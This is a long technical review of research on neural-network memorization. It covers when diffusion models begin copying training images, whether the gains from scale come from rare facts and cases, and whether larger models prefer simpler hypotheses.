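A model trained on a larger dataset usually sees each image less often in a given number of updates, but this doesn't seem to explain why it starts copying later. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same delay when every update used the entire dataset, so that models trained on large and small datasets had seen each image equally often. Favero and colleagues also found that copying began after about the same number of updates whether each update used a few images or all of them.

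Marion and Wu's results conflict with this. In their experiments, doubling the number of images per update halved the number of updates before the onset. The number of passes over the data therefore stayed the same, as we would expect if repetition did matter. The training setups differed, and none of the studies explains the disagreement. In all of them, the onset was proportional to the size of the dataset when the number of images per update was fixed.

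Favero and colleagues explain this proportionality with a simplified mathematical model in which a network learns several patterns at once, and learns a pattern faster when more of the training data supports it. All the images support the patterns they share, so the time needed to learn these hardly depends on the number of images. Only one image supports the details specific to it, and it contributes 1/*P* of the loss in a dataset of *P* images, so learning those details takes a time proportional to *P*. By the same reasoning, an image that appears ten times contributes 10/*P*, and its details should take about a tenth of the time to learn, which would fit the heavy duplication among the images that Stable Diffusion reproduces.

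### Which images models reproduce first

Feldman's theory and the classifier experiments suggest that a model should mainly memorize rare examples. Diffusion models seem to do the opposite, at least in the images they reproduce first.

In the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, Somepalli and colleagues found that the training images most similar to a model's output tended to be simple, with little variation in brightness and small file sizes when compressed. The correlations were about −0.3, so simplicity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in similarity. Some of the correlation may come from the detector, which also produced false matches between images with simple textures.

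In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) compared typical and rare examples more directly. They trained models on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules were more common than others. At intervals during training, they generated 100,000 strings and recorded when each training string first appeared. Strings built with common rules appeared earlier on average, although the training set contained no duplicates.

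One possible reason is that typical strings contain less information for the model to store. To specify a string in this grammar, we choose one of 6 starting symbols and then make 15 choices among 4 rules. Suppose two of these 15 choices are uneven, with each rule's frequency proportional to the inverse square of its rank. The most common rule then takes about 0.5 bits to specify and the rarest about 4.5, while each of the 13 even choices takes 2 bits. A string that uses the most common rule for both uneven choices takes about 30 bits, and one that uses the rarest for both takes about 38. A model that has learned the grammar would need to store about a quarter more information to reproduce the rarer string.

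Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 photographs of celebrities and estimated how typical each one was from 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick. This model also reproduced typical photographs earlier than unusual ones. Before it began to copy whole images, it generated common attributes too often, which the researchers compare to the blandness called "slop". In the grammar experiment, the models reproduced common fragments of strings before whole strings, so a test that detects only complete copies can miss the start of memorization.

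### Why generators may differ from classifiers

The training objective may explain the difference. A classifier that can recognize dogs would barely lower its loss by storing a typical dog photograph. Most of its remaining loss comes from rare and mislabelled images, and it memorizes those. A diffusion model, however, has to predict the noise in every pixel, so even after learning what dogs generally look like, it can still reduce its error on a typical photograph by storing it. Typical images therefore continue to affect training, and the model can reproduce them using features it has learned from other images. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that common features speed up memorization because they affect training so consistently, but the researchers did not test this mechanism.

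Recording when a training image first appears in the output shows when the model generates it, but the model may have stored it earlier. A model that generates common features too often will tend to produce typical training images first, even if it has stored as much about the rare ones.

Membership inference can detect training images that a model never reproduces. Nasr and colleagues trained diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's loss in models that had trained on it with its loss in models that had not. This let them identify 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The easiest images to identify were extremely unusual, like those with high memorization scores in classifiers. The hardest were all duplicates, which have low scores. When the researchers generated about a million images from similar models, they found copies of only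 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the dataset.

So diffusion models can retain traces of many images that they rarely or never generate. This means an early-stopped model that produces no detectable copies may still have memorized something about its training images. The traces are clearest for rare images, which agrees with the bit counts for language models, where unusual passages had the highest unintended memorization.

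A long tail of rare examples seems to slow copying. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models took longer to memorize datasets with more rare strings, especially when the rarity came from the high-level rules that determine a string's overall structure. Typical strings appeared first in both the narrower and the wider networks they tested. On the celebrity photographs, a model with 109 million parameters began copying earlier than one with 63 million, and its copying then increased faster. Larger models therefore seem to start copying earlier, but to copy the same kinds of examples first, although this conclusion rests on only two sizes of each kind of model.

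## Whether gains from scale come mostly from rare facts and rare cases

Covering more of the tail may explain only a small part of why larger models are better, even though Feldman's theorem can seem to imply that it is the main reason.

A larger model might know more rare facts, such as the year a small museum opened. It might have more rare skills, such as converting dates between two little-used calendars. Or it might handle common cases better, for example by predicting the next word of an ordinary news story more confidently. These gains have different implications for memorization. A model has to store the museum's opening year as a separate item if nothing else in the data implies it, whereas a rule for converting dates also works on dates the model has never seen.

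### How a long tail can produce a power law

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. Each tenfold increase in parameters removes about the same share of the avoidable loss, the part a perfect predictor wouldn't have.

A long tail could explain this. Suppose that predicting text requires a long list of items, each of them a fact or a skill, and that text calls for the item at rank *k* with a frequency proportional to *k*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵃ⁾, where *a* is a positive number. A model either masters an item or fails whenever the text calls for it. If it has room for *n* items and masters the *n* most frequent, its error is the combined frequency of all the others. That sum is close to the area under the curve *k*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵃ⁾ to the right of *n*:

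error ∝ *n*⁻ᵃ/*a*

If every item takes the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size, so the error falls as the size to the power −*a*. In the Chinchilla scaling laws, the exponent for model size is 0.34. With *a* = 0.34, a model with ten times as many parameters has 46% of the error (10 to the power −0.34), and one with a hundred times as many has 21%.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived a similar law for the amount of data. His learner memorizes every example and fails only on items it hasn't seen. After *D* examples, it has probably seen the items with frequencies above about 1/*D*. The number of such items is proportional to *D* to the power 1/(1 + *a*), so the error falls as *D* to the power −*a*/(1 + *a*). With *a* = 0.34, ten times as much data reduces the error to 56% of its previous value. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026)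 reports that research on how people learn debugging, assembly and repair work independently arrived at the same exponent.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the version for model size in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, where they call the items quanta. They also built a dataset in which the account is true by design, using 500 subtasks with *a* = 0.4. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. As they widened a small network from 10 to 500 units, it learned the subtasks suddenly, one after another, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly, as the formula predicts. Every subtask had a short rule, so a model does not necessarily have to memorize the rare items in a long tail.

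Capacity and data can also limit a model together. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of distinct text. Repeating the same text doesn't add new rare skills for the extra capacity to hold.

This derivation assumes that gains come from rare items, so it can't show that they do. In it, the model learns common items completely before it learns any rarer ones, so it can improve only by learning rarer items.

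A power law can also arise without a tail of rare cases. Hutter describes a model that approximates a smooth function by dividing the input space into a grid and storing one value per cell. With *d* input variables and *m* cells, the error falls as *m* to the power −1/*d*, even if every input is equally common. With three variables, using ten times as many cells leaves 46% of the error, the same figure as before.

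A long tail in the data may not determine how fast a language model improves. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied synthetic data generated by layers of rules, some much more common than others. When a network had to classify the data, its error eventually fell with the exponent in Hutter's formula. When it had to predict the next token, as language models do, the loss fell at the same long-run rate as when all the rules were equally common, so the tail didn't set the exponent. This result concerns the amount of data, not model size.

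### Why small models lose rare tasks

Small models may fail at rare tasks even when they have enough space to learn them. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that common tasks keep overwriting what a small model learns about rare ones.

Huang and colleagues first consider whether a small model could catch up with a larger one by training on more data. In the Chinchilla formula, the avoidable loss is the sum of a term that shrinks with the number of parameters and a term that shrinks with the number of tokens. Unlimited data removes only the second term, so a small model always keeps some avoidable loss. Huang and colleagues conclude that a large enough model can reach, with limited data, a loss that the small one never will. They support this by comparing an exponent of 0.46 for unlimited data with 0.34 for compute-optimal training. That comparison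 looks mistaken, because the formula gives the same exponent in both cases, but the conclusion holds. With the original Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens, a compute-optimal model has 2.2 times the avoidable loss that it would have with unlimited data. A compute-optimal model about ten times larger would match the smaller model trained on unlimited data.

To find out what the small model misses, Huang and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks with power-law frequencies. All the tasks shared one layer, whose width set how many features the network could represent. Each task depended on many features of decreasing strength, where a feature's strength is how much the task's loss falls when the network learns it. They prove that the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied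 by the feature's strength.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and each has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05, so a network begins to learn the rare task only once it has room for five features.

The trained networks followed this order. Wider networks did better on rare tasks, and training for up to ten times longer did not improve the results. The narrow networks could represent a solution to any one task, so the mixture of tasks prevented them from learning the rare ones.

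Even so, when a larger network learns rare tasks, most of its gain can still come from common ones. If the network in the example grows from four features to ten, it adds two for the rare task and four for the common one. The rare task's own loss falls by 76%, but 61% of the drop in total loss comes from the common task. We can also apply the theorem to 32 tasks with frequencies proportional to 1/*k*. The 16 rarest tasks make up 17% of the data, and they supply about a third of any further gain once a network is wide enough to have several features for every task.

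The theorem describes the best possible network, and Huang and colleagues also explain how training reaches it. The updates from common tasks depend on the network's remaining error on those tasks. A narrow network never has room for all the features useful for common tasks, so these tasks keep producing strong updates that displace what it learned from the last rare example. A wide network nearly solves the common tasks, so their updates are weak and the rare task's features can accumulate.

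They tested this by withholding a rare task for a fixed number of updates and then supplying all the missed examples at once, so the total number of examples stayed the same. With gaps of 1,280 updates, narrow networks learned something from each burst but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps reduced what networks of every width had learned by the end of training, but the reduction was much larger in narrow ones.

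### The same experiment in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with examples of two invented tasks. Each example consisted of two tokens from a set of 100 and an answer. One task was to compare the two tokens according to a hidden ordering, and the other was modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 examples and tested them on the other half. The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

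Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples. They also answered correctly on pairs they had never seen, so they had learned the rule in addition to the training examples. Modular addition was harder, and only the larger models generalized on it, and only when the examples were frequent enough. Here too, inserting 100 examples every 100 batches left a higher loss than inserting one in every batch.

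The evidence for interference inside these models is less direct. Huang and colleagues identified the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured whether updates from ordinary text moved them in the direction that improves the task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average was almost 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model it was 0.10, and the values varied widely between batches. This shows that ordinary text disturbs those neurons more in a small model, but since a positive value would help the task on average, it doesn't show that the text pushes them the wrong way. Eichin and colleagues provide better evidence of reduced overwriting. They found that other training data pushed against heavily copied passages less strongly in larger Pythia models.

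Huang and colleagues suggest that memorization can help a model find a rule, because a model that retains individual examples longer can combine what they have in common. On this view, larger models would gain rare skills partly because they memorize better. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, and the researchers list interference as one of several possible explanations, along with what a model can represent and how efficiently it learns. They also didn't systematically vary the complexity of the inserted tasks or test models above 4 billion parameters.

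The OLMo runs are good evidence that larger models learn rare skills that smaller ones miss. They can't show how much of the total gain comes from such skills, because the researchers chose the tasks and their frequencies.

### Rare facts and the number of parameters

Trivia questions test more directly whether larger models know more rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of questions. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with 10,000. When the researchers retrained a model without the relevant documents, accuracy fell most on the questions that had had many of them, which suggests that the documents caused the higher accuracy.

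These results also contain evidence against the tail account. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the 176-billion-parameter model was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter one. If the larger model got at least 55% of these questions right, it beat the smaller one by more than 41 percentage points. On questions with about ten relevant documents, the gain can't have been more than 25 points, because the larger model got only 25% right. So between these two models, the gain was probably larger on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Both models are old, though, and a smaller model with better training might already answer most questions about well-known facts correctly.

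Li covers a wider range, with 93 open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The test has 1,400 factual questions, sorted by obscurity into seven tiers, of which 1,311 remain after a check for ambiguity. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to average accuracy, and size accounts for 91% of the variation between models (an R² of 0.91). The gain differs between tiers:

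| Tier | Smallest reference model that answers correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 points |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 28 |
| 4 | 235 billion | 30 |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 8 |
| 7 | None | 2 |

In the table, the gain seems concentrated in moderately obscure facts, but the method partly produces this pattern. For example, Li assigned a question to tier 4 because a 235-billion-parameter model answered it and a 32-billion-parameter one did not. The average also weights every tier equally, although common facts come up far more often in ordinary text.

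A fact can be rare even when its subject is well known. For subjects with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding or opening years. For the least known subjects, they correctly answered 30% of the name questions and 26% of the year questions. A famous bridge appears in many documents, but few of them give the year it opened. The rare facts a larger model gains can therefore include facts about very common subjects.

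Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they help show whether total or active parameters matter more. In Li's first version, total parameters predicted factual accuracy better than active ones, with an R² of 0.79 against 0.51. In the revised version, the figures are 0.67 and 0.41. We would expect this if factual accuracy depends on storage, since a fact can be stored in parameters that most tokens don't use.

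In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the first version's analysis. They found that the difference in R² is partly an artefact, because most of the mixture-of-experts models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow for a good fit. The typical error in estimating a model's size was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters. They still agree that total parameters are the better predictor. A mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters did about as well on the questions as an ordinary model of that size.

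Benjamin and Lawrence mainly criticize Li's estimates of the sizes of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Li's first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but its code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise. This floor helped small models, which guess a lot, and flattened the line relating accuracy to size. On a flatter line, the same lead in accuracy implies a much larger model. Benjamin and Lawrence removed the floor, along with 131 questions that were ambiguous, such as those about researchers who share a name, or had wrong answers. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, which they regard as a sign that the method is unreliable, not as the true size. Li's revised estimate, without the penalty, is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

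These problems affect the extrapolation to closed models much more than the relation among open models. Benjamin and Lawrence found that every reasonable subset of the open models they tried showed a gain of about 15 points per tenfold increase in scale.

### Small models that catch up on reasoning but not on facts

Newer small models can match older large ones on many tests of reasoning. Li compared this trend with factual recall at a fixed model size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month among 30 open models. Accuracy on Li's factual questions rose by 0.13 points a month across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. The factual result held up when Benjamin and Lawrence tested it on data from the first version of Li's paper, controlling for developer and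 model family.

Better training can apparently replace size for some kinds of reasoning, but has not done so for obscure facts. This fits the idea that extra parameters are most clearly needed for storage. However, the developers reported the GPQA scores themselves, and may have trained their models with such tests in mind.

The comparison also doesn't show that size has stopped helping with reasoning. Among those 30 models, size alone accounted for about half of the variation in GPQA scores. Even if a developer can now get the same reasoning from a smaller model, a larger model trained with the same methods may still reason better.

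### Which tokens larger models predict better

Comparing the loss of small and large models token by token is the most direct way to find out where the gains come from. Michaud and colleagues did this with Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text held out from training. Larger models predicted more tokens almost perfectly, but these add little to the average loss. Most of the loss came from tokens that took 5 to 10 bits to encode.

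If each token depended on one quantum, an item that a model either masters or doesn't, the loss on that token would drop once, at a particular model size. This happened for some tokens, but for most the loss fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta, which larger models acquire one by one. That would reconcile the observation with the theory, but gradual improvement at a common skill would produce the same pattern.

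The average loss in these models fell with an exponent of only 0.083, so a model ten times larger still had 83% of the loss. This is compatible with the 46% in the derivation, which covers only avoidable loss. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3 bits per token, of which 2 are unavoidable. If a model ten times larger has 46% of the avoidable bit left, its total loss is 2.46 bits, or 82% of the original. We therefore can't infer how heavy the tail is from the measured exponent unless we know the unavoidable loss.

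Sorting words by frequency gives clearer evidence that the gains from scale are concentrated in rare words. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) compared models from four families on newspaper editorials, stories and other texts from studies of human reading. They divided the data into fifths by how common each word is in general and measured surprisal, the number of bits needed to encode a word using a model's predictions. The larger models' advantage was greatest on the rarest fifth of words and much smaller on the rest. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) likewise found that surprisal depends less on word frequency in larger models.

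For the first 1,000 training updates, Pythia models of all sizes had similar surprisal and learned common words first. From about 2,000 updates on, the larger models had lower surprisal than the smaller ones, especially on rare words.

Even a rare word can appear many times in training. A word that makes up one in a million tokens appears about 300,000 times in Pythia's 300 billion tokens of training text. Larger models also seem to predict rare words better partly because they make better use of context. When Oh and colleagues limited the models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, larger models lost more of their accuracy on rare words than smaller ones did. A character's surname may be rare in general but easy to predict once a novel has introduced it, and repeating names from earlier in a text is a common skill. The advantage of larger models on rare words therefore reflects better use of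 context as well as more knowledge of rare facts and cases.

### How much of the gain is in the tail

The claim that gains from scale come mostly from rare facts and cases has the most support for factual recall, if every fact counts equally. Obscure facts far outnumber famous ones, and newer models recall them hardly any better than older models of the same size. If facts were weighted by how often they come up in questions or texts, common facts would account for a larger share of the gains, and BLOOM also improved a lot on those with size.

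The evidence does not establish that rare facts and rare cases account for most of the improvement in language models' average loss with scale. The rarest fifth of words contributes more to the improvement than any other fifth, but its share could still be less than half, and some of it comes from better use of context. The OLMo models' success on unseen pairs shows that gains on rare tasks come from learning rules as well as storing items.

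Image classifiers provide some evidence against the claim that gains from scale come mostly from rare cases. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet with 110 layers had test accuracy 16 points higher than one with 8 layers. Removing the training images that strongly influenced particular test images lowered a different network's accuracy on the same dataset by only about 2.5 points. Including many weaker influences could raise that figure, but it would have to rise a lot for memorized rare images to explain most of the 16-point gain.

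## The claim that bigger models prefer simpler hypotheses

Larger models learn more rare rules and also store more rare items, which leaves open whether size itself favours simple hypotheses. Researchers who think it does have made three different claims:

- **Perfect-fit version:** among networks that fit their training data perfectly, larger ones compute simpler functions.
- **Sequence version:** larger language models give more probability to sequences that a short program can generate.
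- **Compression version:** at equal loss, larger models can be described in fewer bits.

Writers often repeat the claim without saying which version they mean. For example, *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that larger models seem to add a simplicity bias that helps prevent overfitting.

### The inference from double descent

The perfect-fit version comes from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts as evhub (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*. His inference has three premises and a conclusion:

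1. On a fixed dataset, once networks are large enough to reach zero training error, making them larger still improves their accuracy on new data. This is the second descent in double descent.
2. These networks all fit the training data equally well, so the improvement must come from inductive bias, which is whatever makes training settle on one perfect fit instead of another.
3. The inductive bias of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, is approximately a bias towards simplicity.
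4. Therefore, larger networks with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones with zero training error.

Suppose a small network can fit a dataset only by using 50 special cases, while a larger one can also represent a single rule that covers them all. If training favours the rule, the larger network learns the simpler function despite having more parameters.

Hubinger doesn't expect the shortest program that reproduces a network's weights to get shorter as the network grows, because the weights contain a lot of noise. He suspects that larger networks would be simpler if we could count only their "essential complexity". He also accepts that larger networks can be more complex before they reach zero training error.

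He wanted to rebut the idea that simplicity stops mattering as models grow. This relates to his concern about mesa-optimizers, learned models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. He regards them as simple, compressed policies, so a stronger preference for simplicity would make them more likely.

### Objections to the inference

In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepts that double descent happens in some situations but doubts that it happens in most realistic ones. He finds it more plausible that larger models are more complex, and concludes that something odd is happening in double descent. Another commenter, samsamoa, notes that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. If training stops when accuracy on held-out data stops improving, larger models do better across the whole range of sizes.

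This objection is weaker than it looks, because the inference requires only that larger networks do better among those that already fit their training data perfectly. It doesn't require the rise in error that gives double descent its name. The CIFAR-100 networks of Lukasik and colleagues improve slightly, by 2 percentage points in test accuracy between 44 and 110 layers. But early stopping does limit where the inference applies, since a network that stops training early may never fit its data perfectly.

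Large language models don't fit their data perfectly either. Shah expects powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized", meaning they will have too few parameters to fit all their training data. The capacity estimates suggest that current language models already train on far more text than they can store. The perfect-fit version of the claim therefore has little bearing on these models, even if it is true of image classifiers. Hubinger suggests that inductive bias also matters a lot when training is short, but that is a separate argument that double descent doesn't support.

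The premise about stochastic gradient descent has a different problem. John Maxwell, also in the comments, notes that people use "simple" to mean either smooth or short to describe, and a function can be one without being the other. A tall square wave, for example, takes only a few words to describe but isn't smooth, because it jumps between two values. Penalizing large weights makes a network smoother but doesn't shorten its description. Storing the weights at lower precision does shorten it, without making the network smoother. If training favours smooth functions, larger networks might therefore be smoother without being any shorter to describe.

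Hubinger adds in a footnote that if two hypotheses fit equally well and one generalizes better, Occam's razor implies that the better one is simpler. This inference assumes that simplicity is the only reason for better generalization, so the conclusion adds no information about description length beyond what we already knew from the test accuracy.

Hubinger also sketches how a Bayesian learner, which weighs each hypothesis's fit against its prior probability, could show double descent. As more hypotheses become available, the learner first finds ones that fit the data better and then, once the fit is perfect, ones with higher prior probability. Shah replies that such a learner takes the prior into account from the start, so it might never choose a hypothesis that memorizes the data. Hubinger answers that current training methods may weight fit too heavily relative to the prior. If he is right,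 networks could memorize noise that an ideal simplicity-seeking learner would not, and still favour simpler hypotheses among those that fit perfectly.

### Simple sequences in language models

The evidence for the sequence version comes from *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024). They generated number sequences from small arithmetic expressions that combine only the number 2 and the position *i*, counting from zero, using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15, ... They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it, which they could find by listing all the small expressions.

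They then measured the probability that GPT-3 models of several sizes gave to each sequence, cutting every sequence to 30 digits so that those with longer numbers weren't penalized. The probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The largest model, Davinci, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller models such as Ada did. Larger models also needed fewer digits to predict a sequence with high confidence.

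A second experiment with GPT-2 has figures for each model size. Here the sequences consisted of two symbols, and a sequence's complexity was the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has a complexity of 2. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source and averaged their complexity:

| Source of the sequences | Before training | After training |
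|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base (about 124 million parameters) | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium (about 355 million) | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large (about 774 million) | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Sequences chosen uniformly at random averaged 98.36. (This is below 100 because a random sequence often ends with the same symbols it began with, so a slightly shorter block is enough.) Untrained models therefore had a slight bias towards simple sequences, which was the same at every size. The difference between sizes appeared only after training, and most of it was between the two smaller models.

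The effect is hard to attribute to size alone. Text on the web contains many counting sequences, tables and repeated phrases, and a larger model learns the statistics of its training text better, so it would give simple sequences more probability even if size had no effect on which hypotheses training favours. The experiment also measures how complex a model's output is, and a complicated model can produce simple output. For example, a model that had memorized a thousand separate number patterns would do well on this test.

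### From simple output to simple networks

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) uses these results in a broader argument that a good learner should be able to represent almost any function while favouring simple ones. His example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, and uses higher-order terms only when the data require them. Such a model can fit pure noise and still generalize well from structured data.

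He supports this with a bound that holds for a hypothesis *h* with probability 1 − δ:

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(*K*(*h*) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

*K*(*h*) is the number of bits in the shortest program for *h*, given the network's architecture, and *n* is the number of training examples. Suppose *n* is a million and δ is 5%. If *h* compresses to 100,000 bits, its error on new data is at most about 19 percentage points above its training error. If it compresses to 25,000 bits, the gap is at most about 9 points. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, so a large network has a better guarantee than a small one if it compresses to fewer bits.

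Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues as evidence that larger networks have a stronger bias towards solutions with short programs. However, their experiments compared the sequences that models generate or assign high probability to, and did not measure the length of descriptions of the models themselves. Wilson also claims that models with more parameters can be compressed into less memory after training. He proposes that as a network grows, the parameter settings that give simple solutions take up a larger share of the possible settings, which makes them easier for training to find. He calls the reason for the stronger bias an open question, and he grants that large language models often have too few parameters to fit their data perfectly.

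*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that networks favour simple functions. The researchers studied networks that take seven binary inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Those inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and they estimated its complexity with a standard compression method. They set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity.

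How fast the probability falls matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity *K*. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If the probability falls only half as fast, as 2 to the power −*K*/2, the functions of complexity 100 are together 2⁴⁰ times as likely as those of complexity 20.

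Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, which pushes this kind of network into a chaotic regime. They then trained networks with the original bias and networks with the weaker bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on those inputs. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse on the remaining inputs when the target function was simple, but both groups did badly when it was very complex. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites this result as evidence that weakening the bias harms generalization.

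None of this shows that the bias grows with size. Mingard and colleagues found that their small networks closely matched calculations for infinitely wide ones, and concluded that size is not an important factor in why networks generalize in the first place. They leave open whether width affects how well networks generalize. Their results support a preference for simplicity in networks generally, but don't favour any of the three claims about size.

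### Why Bayesian simplicity is not description length

Wilson's explanation treats solutions that take up a large volume of parameter space as having short descriptions. In the classical statistical result that connects the two, a Bayesian learner penalizes each parameter by about half the logarithm of the number of examples. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, point out that this result assumes every parameter setting gives a different distribution. Neural networks violate this assumption because many settings compute the same function.

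They prove a replacement that does apply to neural networks. It uses a code that gives a hypothesis a shorter description if more parameter settings come close to it. If one setting in 1,024 is close enough, the description is 10 bits long. As the number of examples *n* grows, the model's description length is roughly λ log *n*. Here λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the required accuracy rises. In the classical case λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much lower.

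The learning coefficient can be lower for reasons other than brevity. Suppose a computer misreads one of a program's instructions with a small probability *w*, and a single misreading can spoil the answer. The error in the output probabilities is then proportional to *w*, and the excess loss is proportional to *w*². With about a million examples, specifying *w* precisely enough takes about 10 bits. If the program instead runs the instruction three times and takes a majority vote, two misreadings are needed to spoil the answer. The excess loss is then proportional to *w*⁴, and specifying *w* takes only about 5 bits. The version with the vote is longer, but the instruction it protects counts as simpler. So a Bayesian learner may favour robustness to errors as well as brevity.

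This weakens any argument that infers short descriptions directly from volume in parameter space. It weakens the result of Mingard and colleagues less, because they measured the complexity of the functions directly, though only for very small problems. It also complicates comparisons between model sizes. The code of Urdshals and colleagues depends on the architecture, so a small and a large network have different codes, and a fair test of the compression version of the claim needs one code for both.

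### Preference and outcome

A preference for simplicity is a tendency in training to choose simpler hypotheses among those that fit the data equally well. The complexity of the final function depends on both this preference and the data, so a learner with a strong preference for simplicity will still end up with a complex function if no simple one fits.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work this out for an ideal learner that always chooses the shortest two-part code. The first part describes the model and has a fixed length, while the second encodes its prediction errors and grows with the number of examples. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.1 extra bits per example to encode its errors, while a complex rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and no extra bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the simple rule takes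 200 bits in total and the complex one 1,100, so the learner chooses the simple rule. With 100,000 examples, the totals are 10,100 and 1,100, so it chooses the complex rule. The learner prefers the shortest total code in both cases, and its choice switches at 10,000 examples.

The complex rule can even consist of memorized items. Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. Each image also had a colour that was partly informative and a watermark from a set of random patterns. A network could use the watermarks only by memorizing the patterns. The theory predicts that networks will ignore the watermarks until there are enough examples that using them saves more bits than storing the patterns takes. The researchers report that the features their networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the same way as an optimal two-part compressor's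 would.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Matthew Barnett asked whether the claim implied that a person's concept of a dog is simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger replied that the comparison holds only for a fixed dataset. A brain has learned from far more data, so its concept is probably more complicated even if the brain is very good at finding simple models.

If a large network fits 1,000 odd labels that a small one gets wrong, the function it learns may well be more complex. But the two networks don't fit the data equally well, so comparing them can't show which has the stronger preference for simplicity.

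### The argument from memorization

The case against the simplicity claim can be stated in four steps:

1. Larger models store more individual items.
2. Stored items lengthen the description of what a model has learned.
3. A hypothesis with a longer description is less simple.
4. Therefore, larger models do not prefer simpler hypotheses.

Whether larger models store more items depends on the definition of memorization. There is good evidence that they memorize more text verbatim, although mostly duplicated passages. They also have more capacity, but capacity is only an upper limit on what a model stores. For unintended memorization, the answer depends on the size of the dataset. A larger model stores more than a smaller one if the dataset is too big for either to hold, but little more if the dataset already fits in the smaller model.

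The memorization score gives the least support. On CIFAR-100, the average score fell slightly with size once networks fitted nearly all their training images. The perfect-fit version of the claim is about those networks, so the average score is no evidence against it. Some images' scores kept rising, but they are only weak evidence against it, because many of those images had ambiguous or wrong labels that any perfect fit must reproduce. Stronger evidence would be a larger network storing examples that a short rule covers, while a smaller network with the same perfect fit used the rule.

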